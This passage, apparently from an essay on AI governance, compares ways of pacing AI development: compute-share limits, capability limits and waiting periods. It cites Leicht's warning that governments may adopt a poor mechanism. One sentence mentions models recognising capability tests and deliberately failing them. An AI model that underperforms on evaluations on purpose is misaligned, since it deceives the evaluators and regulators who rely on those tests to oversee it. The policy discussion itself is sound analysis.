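Each way of pacing AI development has a weakness. A limit on the share of compute used for capability research, as in Gan's model, is easy to state, but developers could relabel capability research as safety work or product development. A limit on capability needs tests that models can't recognise and deliberately fail. A waiting period is easier to check, at least for an evaluator inside the company, but somebody must decide which models are different enough to trigger it. Leicht expects governments to try some form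 of pacing soon, perhaps after an accident, and warns that they will use a bad mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one by then.
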